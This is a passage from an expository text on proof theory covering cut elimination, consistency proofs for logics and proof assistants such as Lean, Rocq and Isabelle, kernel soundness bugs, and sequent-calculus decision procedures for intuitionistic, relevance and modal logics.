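3. t ⇒ (rule for t → d, from 1)
4. ⇒ (rule for s ∨ t, from 2 and 3)

Without the ban, there is no such proof. When the right side is empty, a branch can end only at a rule without premises, which must be a denial such as ¬d. A set of axioms in this format that contains no denials is therefore consistent. If it does contain denials, one only has to look for proofs made of atoms. The calculus has a slightly weaker subformula property: every formula in a proof is either atomic or part of the final sequent.

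Negri and von Plato show that the method covers every classical axiom without quantifiers, because in classical logic every such axiom is equivalent to a conjunction of formulas of the form "if all of these atoms hold, then at least one of those holds". This is not always true in intuitionistic logic, where an axiom such as (p → q) → r has no cut-free rule of this kind. *Proof analysis beyond geometric theories* describes an extension to geometric implications, which may also assert that something exists. With these rules in a cut-free calculus, a classical proof of a geometric implication is already constructive.

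### A definition that refers to itself

Specifications often define a predicate in terms of itself. For example, a list is either empty or an element followed by a list. Logics for such specifications have rules that replace a defined atom, on either side of a sequent, by the formula that defines it. Problems arise if the logic accepts every definition. Let an atom a have the definition a → ⊥, so that a holds exactly if a leads to a contradiction. Then:

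1. a ⇒ a (initial)
2. ⊥ ⇒ ⊥ (initial)
3. a → ⊥, a ⇒ ⊥ (→L, from 1 and 2)
4. a, a ⇒ ⊥ (definition of a, on the left, from 3)
5. a ⇒ ⊥ (contraction, from 4)
6. ⇒ a → ⊥ (→R, from 5)
7. ⇒ a (definition of a, on the right, from 6)
8. ⇒ ⊥ (cut, from 7 and 5)

The sequent ⇒ ⊥ has no cut-free proof in LJ with this definition. The left side is empty, so no left rule can come last. No right rule introduces ⊥, and the definition rule on the right only introduces a. The only other possible last step is weakening from the empty sequent, which has no cut-free proof. Since line 8 is provable only with cut, cut is not admissible.

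The rewriting procedure fails here because it returns to the original cut, between lines 7 and 5. Line 5 comes from a contraction, so the procedure cuts line 7 against line 4 and then cuts line 7 against the result. Both premises of the upper cut introduce a by its definition, so the procedure replaces that cut with one on a → ⊥, between lines 6 and 3. This formula is larger than a, so the size of the cut increases, which the usual measure does not allow. Reducing the cut on a → ⊥ gives cuts on a and ⊥. Each has an initial sequent as a premise, so both disappear and leave line 5. The lower cut then joins lines 7 and 5 again.

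One could block the proof at several points. Without contraction, it stops at line 4. Schroeder-Heister's *Cut-Elimination in Logics with Definitional Reflection* shows that a logic with contraction cannot keep cut elimination if it also allows implications inside definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof-Theoretic Semantics*, contraction causes trouble only when it merges a copy of the atom that came from an initial sequent with a copy that came from the definition, as in line 5.

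Besides dropping contraction, *Cut Elimination for a Logic with Induction and Co-induction* (2010) lists the option of allowing initial sequents only for atoms that have no definition. One would then have to prove a ⇒ a by unfolding the definition of a, but unfolding it on both sides leads back to a ⇒ a, so the proof can never be completed.

Both repairs limit what someone writing specifications can prove. Without contraction, a proof can use each assumption only once, and without initial sequents for defined atoms, it may be impossible to prove that a defined predicate implies itself, so designers usually keep the rules and restrict the definitions.

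### Which recursive definitions are safe

Abella is a proof assistant for reasoning about programming languages and other systems described by rules. Its logic excludes circular definitions by a condition called stratification. *Ground Stratification for a Logic of Definitions with Induction* (Guermond and Nadathur, 2025) states this condition by giving every atom without variables a level, which is a number or an infinite ordinal. The level of ⊥ is 0, and the level of A ∧ B or A ∨ B is the higher of the levels of A and B. The level of A → B is the higher of the level of B and one more than the level of A. A definition is acceptable if the atom's level is at least that of the formula defining it. Defining a as a → ⊥ fails because the level of a would have to be higher than itself.

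Abella's version requires all atoms with the same predicate to have the same level, whatever their arguments. In effect, a predicate may not occur to the left of an implication in its own definition. This is easy to check, but it rejects some sensible definitions. For example, the even numbers can be defined by the clauses "0 is even" and "n + 1 is even if n is not". Abella's version rejects this definition because "n is not even" means even(n) → ⊥, which puts "even" to the left of an implication. Yet the definition is not circular, because the definition for each number refers only to a smaller one.

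The same pattern matters in practice for proving that two programs behave alike. Two functions are equivalent if they take equivalent arguments to equivalent results, so the definition of equivalence for functions uses equivalence of arguments on the left of an implication. The arguments have a simpler type than the functions, so the definition again refers only to equivalence at simpler types.

Alwen Tiu proposed the weaker condition of ground stratification, under which the level of an atom may depend on its arguments. Giving even(n) the level n makes the definition above acceptable. Tiu proved consistency for a logic with ordinary definitions and induction on the natural numbers. Guermond and Nadathur found that the condition is not safe for predicates with their own induction rules.

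The counterexample keeps "even" as an ordinary definition and adds an inductive definition of "odd" with a single clause: n + 1 is odd if n is not. The induction rule says that all odd numbers have a property S if n + 1 has S whenever n does not. "Even" satisfies this condition by definition. "Not even" does too: if n is not "not even", then n + 1 cannot be even, since that would require n not to be even. Hence every odd number is both even and not even, so there are no odd numbers. But then 0 is not odd, so the clause makes 1 odd, which is a contradiction.

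Their remedy is to require strict stratification for inductive predicates and allow the weaker condition for the rest. They mention an earlier development that had assumed it was safe to do induction directly on a predicate that is not strictly stratified. The usual argument does not need this, because induction on the types works instead. Guermond and Nadathur (2026), in *Ground Stratified Inductive Definitions*, then changed the induction rule to account for the size of the arguments. With the new rule, the logic is consistent even if inductive predicates are only ground stratified.

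These results do not yet justify the weaker condition for all of Abella. *Towards weak stratification for logics of definitions* (Guermond, 2026) adds a quantifier for reasoning about fresh names, but Abella's logic also has coinduction and a mechanism called nominal abstraction, which the results do not yet cover.

Guermond and Nadathur describe cut elimination for their logic as elusive, so they prove consistency indirectly, by translating the logic into a second one whose formulas have no free variables. In the second logic, a proof of "for all x, A(x)" needs a separate premise for every possible value of x, usually infinitely many. They eliminate cut from this second logic, conclude that it does not prove ⊥, and use the translation to show that the original logic does not prove ⊥ either.

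### Arithmetic and the ordinal ε₀

Proof theorists use a similar device for arithmetic. Peano arithmetic has axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and a principle of induction for every formula A: if A(0) holds, and A(n) implies A(n + 1) for every n, then A holds for all numbers. The ordinary cut-elimination procedure cannot deal with induction. If a proof uses induction only to obtain A(5), five cuts can replace it, taking A from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on, but if the proof needs A for all numbers, no finite number of cuts can replace it.

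Kurt Schütte's later version of Gentzen's argument replaces induction with the ω-rule, which infers "for all n, A(n)" from the infinitely many premises A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. Proofs become infinite trees, although every branch is finite. Their heights may be infinite, so one measures them with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, and later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. ε₀ is the first ordinal after all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

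The procedure removes the most complex cuts first, and each pass can raise the height of the proof from α to about ω^α. A proof in Peano arithmetic contains only finitely many cuts before the translation, so their complexity is bounded and finitely many passes are enough. The height starts well below ε₀ and stays below it after any finite number of passes. The resulting proof is cut-free, and as before, no cut-free proof ends in the empty sequent.

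Gentzen's own consistency proofs kept derivations finite. The 1938 version assigns each derivation an ordinal below ε₀, and any derivation of a contradiction can be rewritten as another with a smaller ordinal. Since ordinals cannot decrease forever, no derivation of a contradiction exists. In their paper on implicit contraction, Negri and von Plato find one step of the 1938 proof strikingly similar to a cut-elimination procedure that avoids mix, and they conjecture that Gentzen first proved the Hauptsatz this way in 1933.

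By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. A consistency proof for Peano arithmetic must therefore use something that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. In Gentzen's proof, as De and van der Giessen note, this is transfinite induction up to ε₀. The rest of the proof is elementary. Peano arithmetic can prove transfinite induction up to each particular ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself.

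Gentzen's proof replaces trust in induction for arbitrarily complicated formulas with trust in one longer induction for simple, computable properties, so it will not persuade somebody who doubts arithmetic altogether. This difficulty does not arise for LK and LJ, which contain no arithmetic and whose consistency proofs need only ordinary induction on the size of formulas and the height of derivations.

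Most logics for verifying programs contain arithmetic, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they could prove their own consistency only if they were inconsistent. A claim that such a logic has been proved consistent is therefore incomplete without the proof's assumptions.

### Second-order logic and Takeuti's conjecture

The usual induction on the size of the cut formula fails for second-order logic, which can quantify over properties and propositions as well as objects. For example, let F be the formula "for every proposition X, X ∨ ¬X". Using F means choosing a proposition for X, and F itself is a permitted choice. A cut on F can therefore turn into a cut on F ∨ ¬F, which is larger.

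In 1953 Gaisi Takeuti conjectured that cut elimination still holds. William Tait proved this for second-order logic in 1966 by a semantic method, and Moto-o Takahashi and Dag Prawitz soon proved it for higher-order logic as well. Jean-Yves Girard later derived the second-order result from the theorem that every program in System F, a typed language, terminates.

A very weak theory of arithmetic proves that Takeuti's conjecture holds if and only if second-order arithmetic is 1-consistent. A theory is 1-consistent if, whenever it proves that some number has a property that a computer can check, such a number exists. This is stronger than consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, second-order arithmetic cannot prove Takeuti's conjecture unless it is inconsistent. Second-order logic is this closely related to arithmetic because it can define the natural numbers as the objects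 that have every property that holds of 0 and, whenever it holds of an object, also holds of its successor. Induction follows from this definition.

Pure second-order logic is easy to prove consistent. All its rules, including cut, preserve truth in a model with only one object, and the empty sequent is false in that model, so the rules cannot derive it. Cut elimination for this logic is far harder to prove. When a strong logic only needs to be shown consistent, constructing a model may therefore take much less work than proving cut elimination.

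Proof theorists are still looking for an explicit ordinal that plays the part of ε₀ for second-order arithmetic. *Proofs that Modify Proofs, 1/2* (Towsner 2025) analyses arithmetic with definitions by fixed points, up to a fragment around the strength of parameter-free Π¹₂-comprehension. This axiom scheme asserts the existence of sets defined by quantifying over other sets, first universally and then existentially. Towsner calls existing analyses at this level notoriously difficult, and presents the paper as a preview of another that extends the method to full second-order arithmetic.

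### How proof assistants justify their logics

Few large verification projects work in a bare sequent calculus. Most use a proof assistant, and the arguments for the consistency of these assistants vary.

Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Agda treat a proposition as a type and a proof as a program of that type. Their counterpart of cut elimination is normalization, which runs a program until no step of computation remains. A fully computed program of a data type must begin with one of the type's constructors, and the type for falsehood has none. If every program can be fully computed without changing its type, then no program has the type for falsehood, so falsehood has no proof.

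The circular definition also has a counterpart, a data type T whose only constructor takes a function from T to the false type and returns an element of T. One can then write a program of the false type, and running it reproduces the same program forever, just as the cut on a did. Rocq, Agda and Lean reject such types by a positivity check, which forbids a constructor from taking a function whose input is the type being defined.

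This argument applies only to the system without extra axioms, because an axiom is a program with no instructions for running it. If a user adds excluded middle as an axiom, a fully computed proof may consist of the axiom's name applied to something, so looking at constructors is no longer enough to establish consistency. The published normalization proofs also cover core theories, not every feature that Rocq and Agda implement. By Gödel's theorem, normalization for Rocq's full theory cannot be proved in Rocq itself. The MetaRocq project, which formalizes Rocq's core theory inside Rocq and verifies a type checker for it, assumes normalization.

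The argument does not work for Lean, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal and lets a proposition quantify over all propositions, including itself. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand showed in 2020 that normalization fails in a type theory with these features, by constructing a term whose computation never ends. Their result does not show that Lean is inconsistent, but it means that Lean's consistency needs a different justification.

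Mario Carneiro had already proved Lean's consistency in 2019, using a model in set theory. Types become sets, functions between types become functions between sets, and a proposition becomes a set with one element if it is true and none if it is false. The rules preserve this interpretation, so the false proposition has no proof. The model also satisfies the axioms Lean users normally rely on, including the axiom of choice. The construction needs the usual axioms of set theory and, for each finite n, the existence of n inaccessible cardinals, which are sizes large enough for Lean's hierarchy of types. Carneiro showed that no weaker assumption of this kind would be enough, because one can build models of set theory with n inaccessible cardinals in Lean.

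Carneiro also found that Lean's type checker only approximates the theory on paper. Its check for whether two expressions are equal by computation is not transitive. *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, from a collection of test cases for Lean checkers, contains three functions that show this. Lean's checker equates the first with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. By itself this is a nuisance, since the checker may reject a correct proof. The test combines it with a faulty rule for recursion to build a proof of falsehood, and a correct checker must reject that proof.

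HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL use higher-order logic with simple types, and their consistency is also proved with a model. The model interprets every type as a non-empty set. Every rule preserves truth in the model and falsehood is not true in it, so falsehood cannot be proved. Ordinary set theory is enough to construct this model. But users constantly define new constants and types, and the argument holds only if the logic still has a model after each addition.

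In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu reported that Isabelle/HOL allowed a constant and a type to be defined in terms of each other, leading to a contradiction. They defined a type containing only "true" and the truth value c, and defined c to mean that this type has more than one element. If c is true, the type has only one element, so c is false. If c is false, the type has two elements, so c is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions among constants but did not detect circularity that involved a type. The developers have since fixed this.

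A set-theoretic model can establish consistency even when cut elimination fails. The usual calculus for S5, for example, needs cut to prove some theorems, but it is consistent because all its rules are valid in the models of S5. Cut elimination is the better choice when a new logic has no accepted models, or when the proof should assume as little as possible. It also provides the subformula property, which a model does not.

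### What a consistent logic leaves unprotected

Consistency is a property of the logic's rules, so it does not ensure that a specification is right. If the library's policy consists of the single formula d, we can correctly prove that Alice may download regardless of her status, and the policy contains no contradiction. We can also correctly prove that a sorting program that always returns an empty list meets a specification that requires only output in increasing order.

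Added axioms carry a similar risk. If they contradict each other, an intensive search for proofs may uncover it. A false but consistent axiom is harder to detect. Someone who verifies a storage system assuming that a disk never loses data may find no contradiction and still lose data. Rocq and Lean have commands that list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a reviewer should run them before relying on the theorem.

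Finally, the program that checks proofs may have bugs. Most proof assistants limit this risk by allowing only a small part of the program, the kernel, to accept theorems. Kernels have bugs too, and it was possible to prove a falsehood in some versions of HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar.

Lean had several such cases in 2026. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with the help of AI, and it contained none of the placeholders that mark an unfinished proof. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof on 28 July to a short proof of False, Lean's name for ⊥. The developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

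According to the release notes of Lean (2026), the fault was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types, a class of recursive data types. In some cases the kernel accepted a component without type-checking it. The bug also affected comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had another, which Kumar also demonstrated. A single malicious proof could therefore have exploited both programs. The notes advise users to upgrade nanoda as well.

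Less than a week earlier, Patrick Hulin had found a different kernel bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. In its notes on the fix, Lean (2026) rated this bug as less serious because exploiting it required running a program in the same process as the kernel, where there were already simpler ways to cheat.

Some such faults are outside the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 displaying a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts pieces of text, and it affected every stable version up to that one.

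None of these bugs contradicts Carneiro's consistency result, because the model covers the rules of Lean's type theory and the faulty versions accepted arguments that broke those rules. A practical precaution for an important proof is to check it again with an independent checker, keep both programs up to date, and record which versions accepted it.

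## How to turn the subformula property into a decision procedure

The consistency proof for LK and LJ only had to show that one sequent, the empty one, has no cut-free proof. A decision procedure must do this for every unprovable sequent, so it needs a rule for when it can safely stop searching. The subformula property helps by limiting the formulas that can appear in the search. For many propositional logics, the procedure is as follows.

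1. List the subformulas of the formula in question. If the calculus has the subformula property, a cut-free proof contains no other formulas.
2. Show that only finitely many sequents made from these subformulas matter. This requires a reason to disregard extra copies of a formula.
3. Search backward from the formula, trying every rule that could have produced each sequent. This requires that only finitely many rule instances have a given conclusion. Cut violates this condition because the cut formula could be anything.
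4. Stop a branch when a sequent repeats. This loop check requires an argument that a proof never has to repeat a sequent on the same branch.
5. If every attempt fails, answer "not provable". Giving a countermodel as well requires models in which the calculus is sound, and a way to build one from the failed attempts.

In LJ, step 2 follows from weakening and contraction. With these rules, a sequent with two copies of a formula on the left is provable exactly when the sequent with one copy is, so we can treat the left side as a set. A formula with n subformulas has 2ⁿ sets of subformulas, and each sequent has one subformula on the right, so there are at most 2ⁿ × n sequents.

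Gentzen used a version of this argument in 1935 to show that propositional intuitionistic logic is decidable. Bimbó (2020), in *The development of decidability proofs based on sequent calculi*, notes that this was an open problem at the time, and that Kurt Gödel had already ruled out a solution by finite truth tables. Gentzen allowed up to three copies of each formula and worked forwards from the initial sequents, applying every rule in every possible way until nothing new appeared. The formula is provable if it is among the derived sequents. Haskell Curry later reversed the direction of the search, and Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook added the loop check.

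### Peirce's law in intuitionistic logic

Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is provable in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic. It has five subformulas: p, q, p → q, (p → q) → p and the whole formula. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible left sides and five possible right sides, so at most 160 sequents matter. (The formula does not contain ⊥, so no sequent in its proof can have an empty right side.)

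For backward search, it is convenient to build weakening and contraction into the other rules, as Kleene did. Only three rules are needed here:

- Γ ⇒ C is initial if C is in Γ.
- To prove Γ ⇒ A → B, prove A, Γ ⇒ B.
- If Γ contains A → B, then to prove Γ ⇒ C, prove both Γ ⇒ A and B, Γ ⇒ C.

The last rule keeps A → B in both premises, so a proof can use it again without a separate contraction rule. *A Kleene-inspired sequent system for a minimal logic of evidence and truth* (Grandinetti and Rodrigues, 2026) uses the same technique to get a simple backward decision procedure for a logic that tolerates conflicting evidence.

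Let X stand for (p → q) → p. The search runs as follows.

1. ⇒ X → p: only →R applies, and it requires X ⇒ p.
2. X ⇒ p: only →L applies, and it requires X ⇒ p → q and p, X ⇒ p. The sequent p, X ⇒ p is initial, so X ⇒ p → q remains.
3. X ⇒ p → q: using →L would require X ⇒ p → q again, so the loop check stops that attempt. Using →R requires p, X ⇒ q.
4. p, X ⇒ q: only →L applies, and one of its premises is p, X ⇒ q again. The loop check stops this attempt too.

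No options remain, so Peirce's law has no intuitionistic proof. The search meets at most six of the 160 sequents.

The search can safely stop at a repeated sequent. If a sequent occurs twice on one branch of a proof, we can replace the proof of the lower occurrence with the shorter proof of the upper one. Doing this until no repeats remain shows that every provable sequent has a proof without them.

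The loop check can cause errors in programs that store failed sequents to avoid searching for them again. Suppose the search for a proof of S leads to T, and the only way to prove T leads back to S. The loop check stops the search there, but T is still provable if S has another proof. A program that has recorded T as unprovable may then reject a valid formula elsewhere.

### Reading off the countermodel

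A model for intuitionistic logic consists of worlds that represent stages of knowledge. An atom that is true at one stage stays true at every later stage. A → B is true at a stage if, from that stage on, B is true whenever A is.

The failed search for Peirce's law gives two worlds. The sequents X ⇒ p and X ⇒ p → q have the same left side and describe one world, w, where X should be true and both p and p → q false. The step to p, X ⇒ q adds an assumption, so it leads to a later world, v, where p is true and q is false. The model is therefore:

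| World | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| w (earlier) | false | false |
| v (later) | true | false |

At v, p is true but q is not, so p → q is false at both worlds. Then (p → q) → p is true at w, since there is no world where p → q is true and p is false. But p is false at w, so Peirce's law is false there. The repeated sequents require no more worlds, because they describe worlds already in the model.

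A countermodel is useful in verification because we can check it without trusting the search. It may also show why the formula fails. Here, we do not know p at w, but we could still learn it without ever learning q.

### The classical search succeeds

Classical sequents can have several formulas on the right, so there may be up to 2⁵ × 2⁵ = 1,024 of them for Peirce's law. But the search finds a proof almost immediately:

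1. p ⇒ p, q (initial)
2. ⇒ p, p → q (→R, from 1)
3. p ⇒ p (initial)
4. (p → q) → p ⇒ p (→L, from 2 and 3)
5. ⇒ ((p → q) → p) → p (→R, from 4)

The difference arises at line 2, where the classical rule keeps the original goal, p, on the right alongside p → q. The intuitionistic rule must replace p with p → q, so when p later appears on the left, there is no p on the right to match it.

### Rules that need no backtracking

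The classical search doesn't need a loop check, because each step removes a connective and a branch therefore cannot be longer than the number of connectives in the original sequent. The search can also apply the invertible rules from the section on cut elimination in any order without trying alternatives, because under these rules a provable conclusion always has provable premises.

A failed branch ends in a sequent of atoms in which no atom appears on both sides. Making the atoms on the left true and the rest false gives a countermodel. Suppose the library's policy lacked the rule for staff, t → d, and someone asked whether s → d and s ∨ t still imply d. One branch of the search would end at t ⇒ d, s. Its countermodel is a member of staff who is not a student and may not download, a case that the missing rule would have excluded.

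The branches are short, but there may be exponentially many of them. A single falsifying assignment shows that a formula is not provable, and it is easy to check, so provability in classical propositional logic is in co-NP.

In intuitionistic logic, some rules are not invertible. For example, p ∨ q ⇒ q ∨ p is provable, but a search that begins by choosing a disjunct on the right gets p ∨ q ⇒ q or p ∨ q ⇒ p, neither of which is provable. Splitting p ∨ q on the left first avoids this. Provers therefore apply invertible rules as early as possible and backtrack only over the others.

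With Kleene's rules, intuitionistic search runs in polynomial space: its memory use grows at most polynomially with the length of the formula, though it may take exponential time. The left side never loses a formula, so it can grow at most n times, and between these increases at most n different formulas can appear on the right. A branch without repeats therefore contains at most n(n + 1) sequents, or 30 for Peirce's law. The program can explore one branch at a time and reuse the memory for the next. In 1979 Richard Statman showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial space.

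### A calculus without contraction

An intuitionistic proof sometimes has to use an implication twice. Let N be (p ∨ ¬p) → ⊥. To prove N ⇒ ⊥, the search uses N once and obtains N ⇒ p ∨ ¬p. Choosing ¬p gives p, N ⇒ ⊥, and a second use of N gives p, N ⇒ p ∨ ¬p, which can be proved by choosing p. If the rule had discarded N after its first use, the search would have failed. But because N stays in the premises, a search can also keep returning to the same sequent and never terminate.

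In 1992 Roy Dyckhoff published a calculus that avoids both problems. It replaces →L with separate rules for different kinds of implication:

| Formula on the left | What replaces it |
|---|---|
| p → B, when the atom p is also on the left | B |
| (A ∧ B) → C | A → (B → C) |
| (A ∨ B) → C | A → C and B → C |
| (A → B) → C | In one premise, B → C, with A → B as the new goal; in the other, C, with the old goal |

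No rule repeats the formula it works on. We can prove termination by giving every formula a weight, roughly its length with ∧ counting slightly more than the other connectives. Each rule replaces a formula with one or more lighter ones, which can only happen finitely many times. The search therefore stops without comparing sequents.

For Peirce's law, X ⇒ p now requires q → p ⇒ p → q and p ⇒ p. The first requires p, q → p ⇒ q. No rule applies to that sequent, because the rule for q → p needs q on the left, so the search fails without looping. N also causes no trouble, because the rule for disjunction splits it into p → ⊥ and ¬p → ⊥, and the proof uses each once.

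Dyckhoff's calculus does not quite have the subformula property. For instance, B → C need not be a subformula of (A → B) → C. But a decision procedure needs a guarantee that the search ends, and a decreasing weight provides this just as well as a finite list of subformulas does.

### When copies matter: Kripke's method

Treating the left side of a sequent as a set requires both weakening and contraction. Relevance logics reject weakening because they accept an implication only if its assumption contributes to its conclusion. The number of copies of a formula then matters, so even one formula on the left can produce infinitely many sequents, starting with "A ⇒ C" and "A, A ⇒ C". If the logic has contraction, backward search can keep adding copies and may never repeat a sequent.

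In May 1959 Nuel Belnap told Saul Kripke that no decision procedure was known for one such logic, the implicational part of the logic of entailment. According to the letters Bimbó quotes, Belnap thought that "contraction is the stumbling block". Kripke sent a solution in a two-page letter that September. The argument is easiest to follow for a closely related logic, relevant implication.

The proof first builds a limited amount of contraction into →L, so that merging copies of a formula never makes a proof taller. This allows a stronger loop check, which stops a branch whenever a sequent matches an earlier one on that branch except for extra copies of formulas. A proof of the larger sequent would give a proof of the earlier one that is no taller, so the steps between them are unnecessary.

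We still have to show that this check eventually stops every branch. Sequents whose left sides contain only A and B can be described by pairs (m, n), where m is the number of copies of A and n the number of copies of B. Once a branch contains (2, 3), every later pair must have fewer than two copies of A or fewer than three of B. The next pair might be (1, 50), but then every later pair with one A must have fewer than 50 copies of B. By Kripke's lemma, such a sequence must end, for any finite number of distinct formulas. In modern terms, the pairs form a well-quasi-order, which means that every infinite sequence contains an element that is less than or equal to a later one.

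There are only finitely many sets of subformulas, so an infinite branch would have to contain infinitely many sequents that differ only in how many copies of each formula they have, which the lemma rules out. Each sequent also has finitely many possible premises, so the whole search is finite.

Kripke recognised that the lemma does not in general bound the length of the search. Later results showed that the complexity of the decision problem depends heavily on the connectives. Sylvain Schmitz showed that the problem for relevant implication alone is complete for doubly exponential time. Alasdair Urquhart had already shown that when conjunction is added, the running time exceeds every primitive recursive function, a class that includes towers of exponentials of any height.

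Joachim Lambek's calculi for analysing grammar are much simpler to decide because they have no structural rules. Every backward step removes a connective, so the search must stop. Bimbó remarks that decidability follows from the admissibility of cut for these calculi, and that people often mistakenly assume the same of other calculi. This assumption is risky for bunched and linear logic, which restrict weakening and contraction without abolishing them.

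### The modal logic K

K is the basic logic of □, with no conditions on which worlds can access which. Its sequent calculus adds one rule to the classical ones: from Γ ⇒ A, infer □Γ, Σ ⇒ □A, Δ, where Σ and Δ contain any other formulas. Reading the rule backward moves to a new world where A should fail. Every formula that followed a □ on the left must hold there, and the rule drops the remaining formulas because they describe the old world.

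The search first applies the classical rules until only atoms and formulas beginning with □ are left. It must then choose a boxed formula on the right and apply the modal rule to it. Each use of the modal rule removes a layer of boxes, so the search ends without a loop check.

The search may have to backtrack on this choice, and the countermodel combines all the failed attempts. For example, □(p ∨ q) ⇒ □p, □q is not provable. Choosing □p leads to p ∨ q ⇒ p, which fails in a world where only q is true. Choosing □q leads to p ∨ q ⇒ q, which fails in a world where only p is true. A world that can access both worlds makes □(p ∨ q) true and both □p and □q false.

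Richard Ladner showed in 1977 that K is PSPACE-complete. The polynomial bound on space comes from exploring one accessible world at a time. The program tries □p and, if that fails, discards the attempt and tries □q, so it never has to store the whole countermodel.

### Provability logic

In some logics accessibility is transitive, so anything true in all accessible worlds is also true in all worlds accessible from those. The □ rule of K4, which is K with transitivity, therefore infers □Γ ⇒ □A from □Γ, Γ ⇒ A, keeping the boxed assumptions in the premise. The number of nested boxes need not fall from conclusion to premise, so the search can loop.

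Proof search for Löb's axiom, □(□p → p) → □p, loops in K4. Proving □(□p → p) ⇒ □p requires proving □(□p → p), □p → p ⇒ p. Using the implication □p → p then requires proving □(□p → p) ⇒ □p, p, and choosing □p on the right leads back to □(□p → p), □p → p ⇒ p. The search fails, and the loop corresponds to a countermodel with a single world that can access itself and where p is false.

GL excludes such models by allowing no infinite chains of accessible worlds. Its rule, which made cut elimination difficult, is the K4 rule with □A added to the left of the premise. In the search for a proof of Löb's axiom, the extra □p on the left matches the □p on the right, so the search succeeds.

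The same feature makes every search in GL terminate. Once the search has applied the rule to □A, □A stays on the left in every later world on the branch. If □A appears on the right again, the sequent is initial. Each boxed subformula can therefore introduce at most one new world on a branch.

For ordinary sequents, this makes it easy to keep the search in polynomial space. Nested sequents are harder because the subformula property limits the formulas at each world, but the tree of worlds can still grow exponentially. For this reason, a 2023 implementation by Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi that used labelled sequents needed exponential space.

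*Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents* solves the problem by storing only one branch of the proof and one path through the tree of worlds. When several boxed formulas on the right call for new worlds, the algorithm tries the formulas one at a time and stops when one succeeds. With N subformulas, the path has at most N + 1 worlds, each with at most N formulas on either side, so the current sequent has size at most 2N² + 3N. Each rule application makes the sequent larger, so a branch has O(N²) steps, and storing them all takes O(N⁴) space.

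Because the algorithm discards paths to save memory, it returns only yes or no. The correctness proof shows that the discarded paths would fit together into a countermodel. But a countermodel can be exponentially large, so an algorithm that stores one cannot always stay within polynomial space. An engineer who needs to find out why a specification fails may be better off with an algorithm that uses more memory but returns a countermodel.

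### Intuitionistic modal logics

*Intuitionistic Monotone Modal Logic* (Dalmonte and de Groot, 2026) mentions hardware verification and access control among the uses of modal operators in intuitionistic logic. Models for these logics have one relation that leads from a world to later stages of knowledge and another that leads to accessible worlds. The difficulty of the decision problem depends heavily on how the two relations interact.

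The weakest logics in this family, CK and WK, require no interaction between accessibility and later stages. They have ordinary sequent calculi and are decidable in polynomial space. FIK requires that if a world w can access a world z, then every later stage of w can access some later stage of z. IK also requires that every later stage of z be accessible from some later stage of w. Logicians have conjectured that IK is non-elementary, which would mean that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time of any decision procedure for it.

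An earlier calculus for the intuitionistic modal logic FIK decided the logic and produced finite countermodels, but it was unclear how to derive a complexity bound from it. *Taming Complexity in Intuitionistic Modal Logic* (Gao and Olivetti, 2026) shows that exponential space is enough to decide FIK. It uses sequents with only one level of nesting, which describe the current world and the worlds directly accessible from it. To go further, the proof search moves to one of those worlds and drops the rest. Some rules that are invertible for the current world are therefore not invertible for an accessible one. For example, proving an implication inside an accessible world discards everything known outside it.

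The simpler sequents required a new proof that cut is admissible. Gao and Olivetti had to eliminate two kinds of cut together, one at the current world and one inside an accessible world, because removing one kind can create the other. Whether FIK needs exponential space is still open.

IK4, which adds transitivity to IK, is an even clearer example of a logic where cut elimination does not by itself give a decision procedure. Alex Simpson had cut-free calculi for it in the 1990s but could not show that proof search terminates. The subformula property leaves only finitely many possible labels for each world in a nested sequent, but the tree of worlds can be arbitrarily large. Unlike in GL, the rules do not limit its depth. Piazza (2026), in *A Kruskal Decision Procedure for Intuitionistic Modal Logic IK4*, proves that the logic is decidable.

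Piazza compares these trees roughly as Kripke compared numbers of copies. One tree embeds in another if it fits inside it so that the roots coincide, each world's assumptions are among those of its counterpart, and the formula to be proved is in the corresponding place. A single step between worlds may become a longer path. If the smaller sequent is provable, so is the larger one, because adding assumptions preserves provability and transitivity turns a longer path into a single step. Kruskal's tree theorem implies that every infinite sequence of such trees contains one that embeds in a later one. Hence a sequent is provable exactly when at least one of finitely many minimal provable sequents embeds in it.

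The algorithm looks for these minimal sequents by working forwards, as Gentzen's did. It starts with the initial sequents, and in each round it adds whatever follows by one more rule and keeps only the minimal results. Kruskal's theorem guarantees that eventually nothing new appears, but it does not provide a way to compute each round, since a rule could apply somewhere inside an arbitrarily large tree.

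Piazza therefore also proves that a minimal conclusion needs only a small part of the tree: the root, the world with the formula to be proved, the worlds where the rule acts, the counterparts of the worlds in the minimal premises, and the points where paths between these branch. If the rule acts at a worlds and the minimal premises have b worlds in total, the conclusion needs at most 2(a + 2 + b) − 1 worlds. For a rule that acts at one world and has two premises with three worlds each, the bound is 17. The algorithm can check all trees up to this size, so it can carry out each round and recognise when nothing new has appeared.

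This shows that an algorithm exists, but Kruskal's theorem gives no useful bound on the number of rounds. The decidability of IK4 therefore does not imply that a tool based on it would be practical.

The table summarises what makes the search finite and how hard each problem is.

| Logic | What makes the search finite | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Classical propositional | Every step removes a connective | co-NP-complete |
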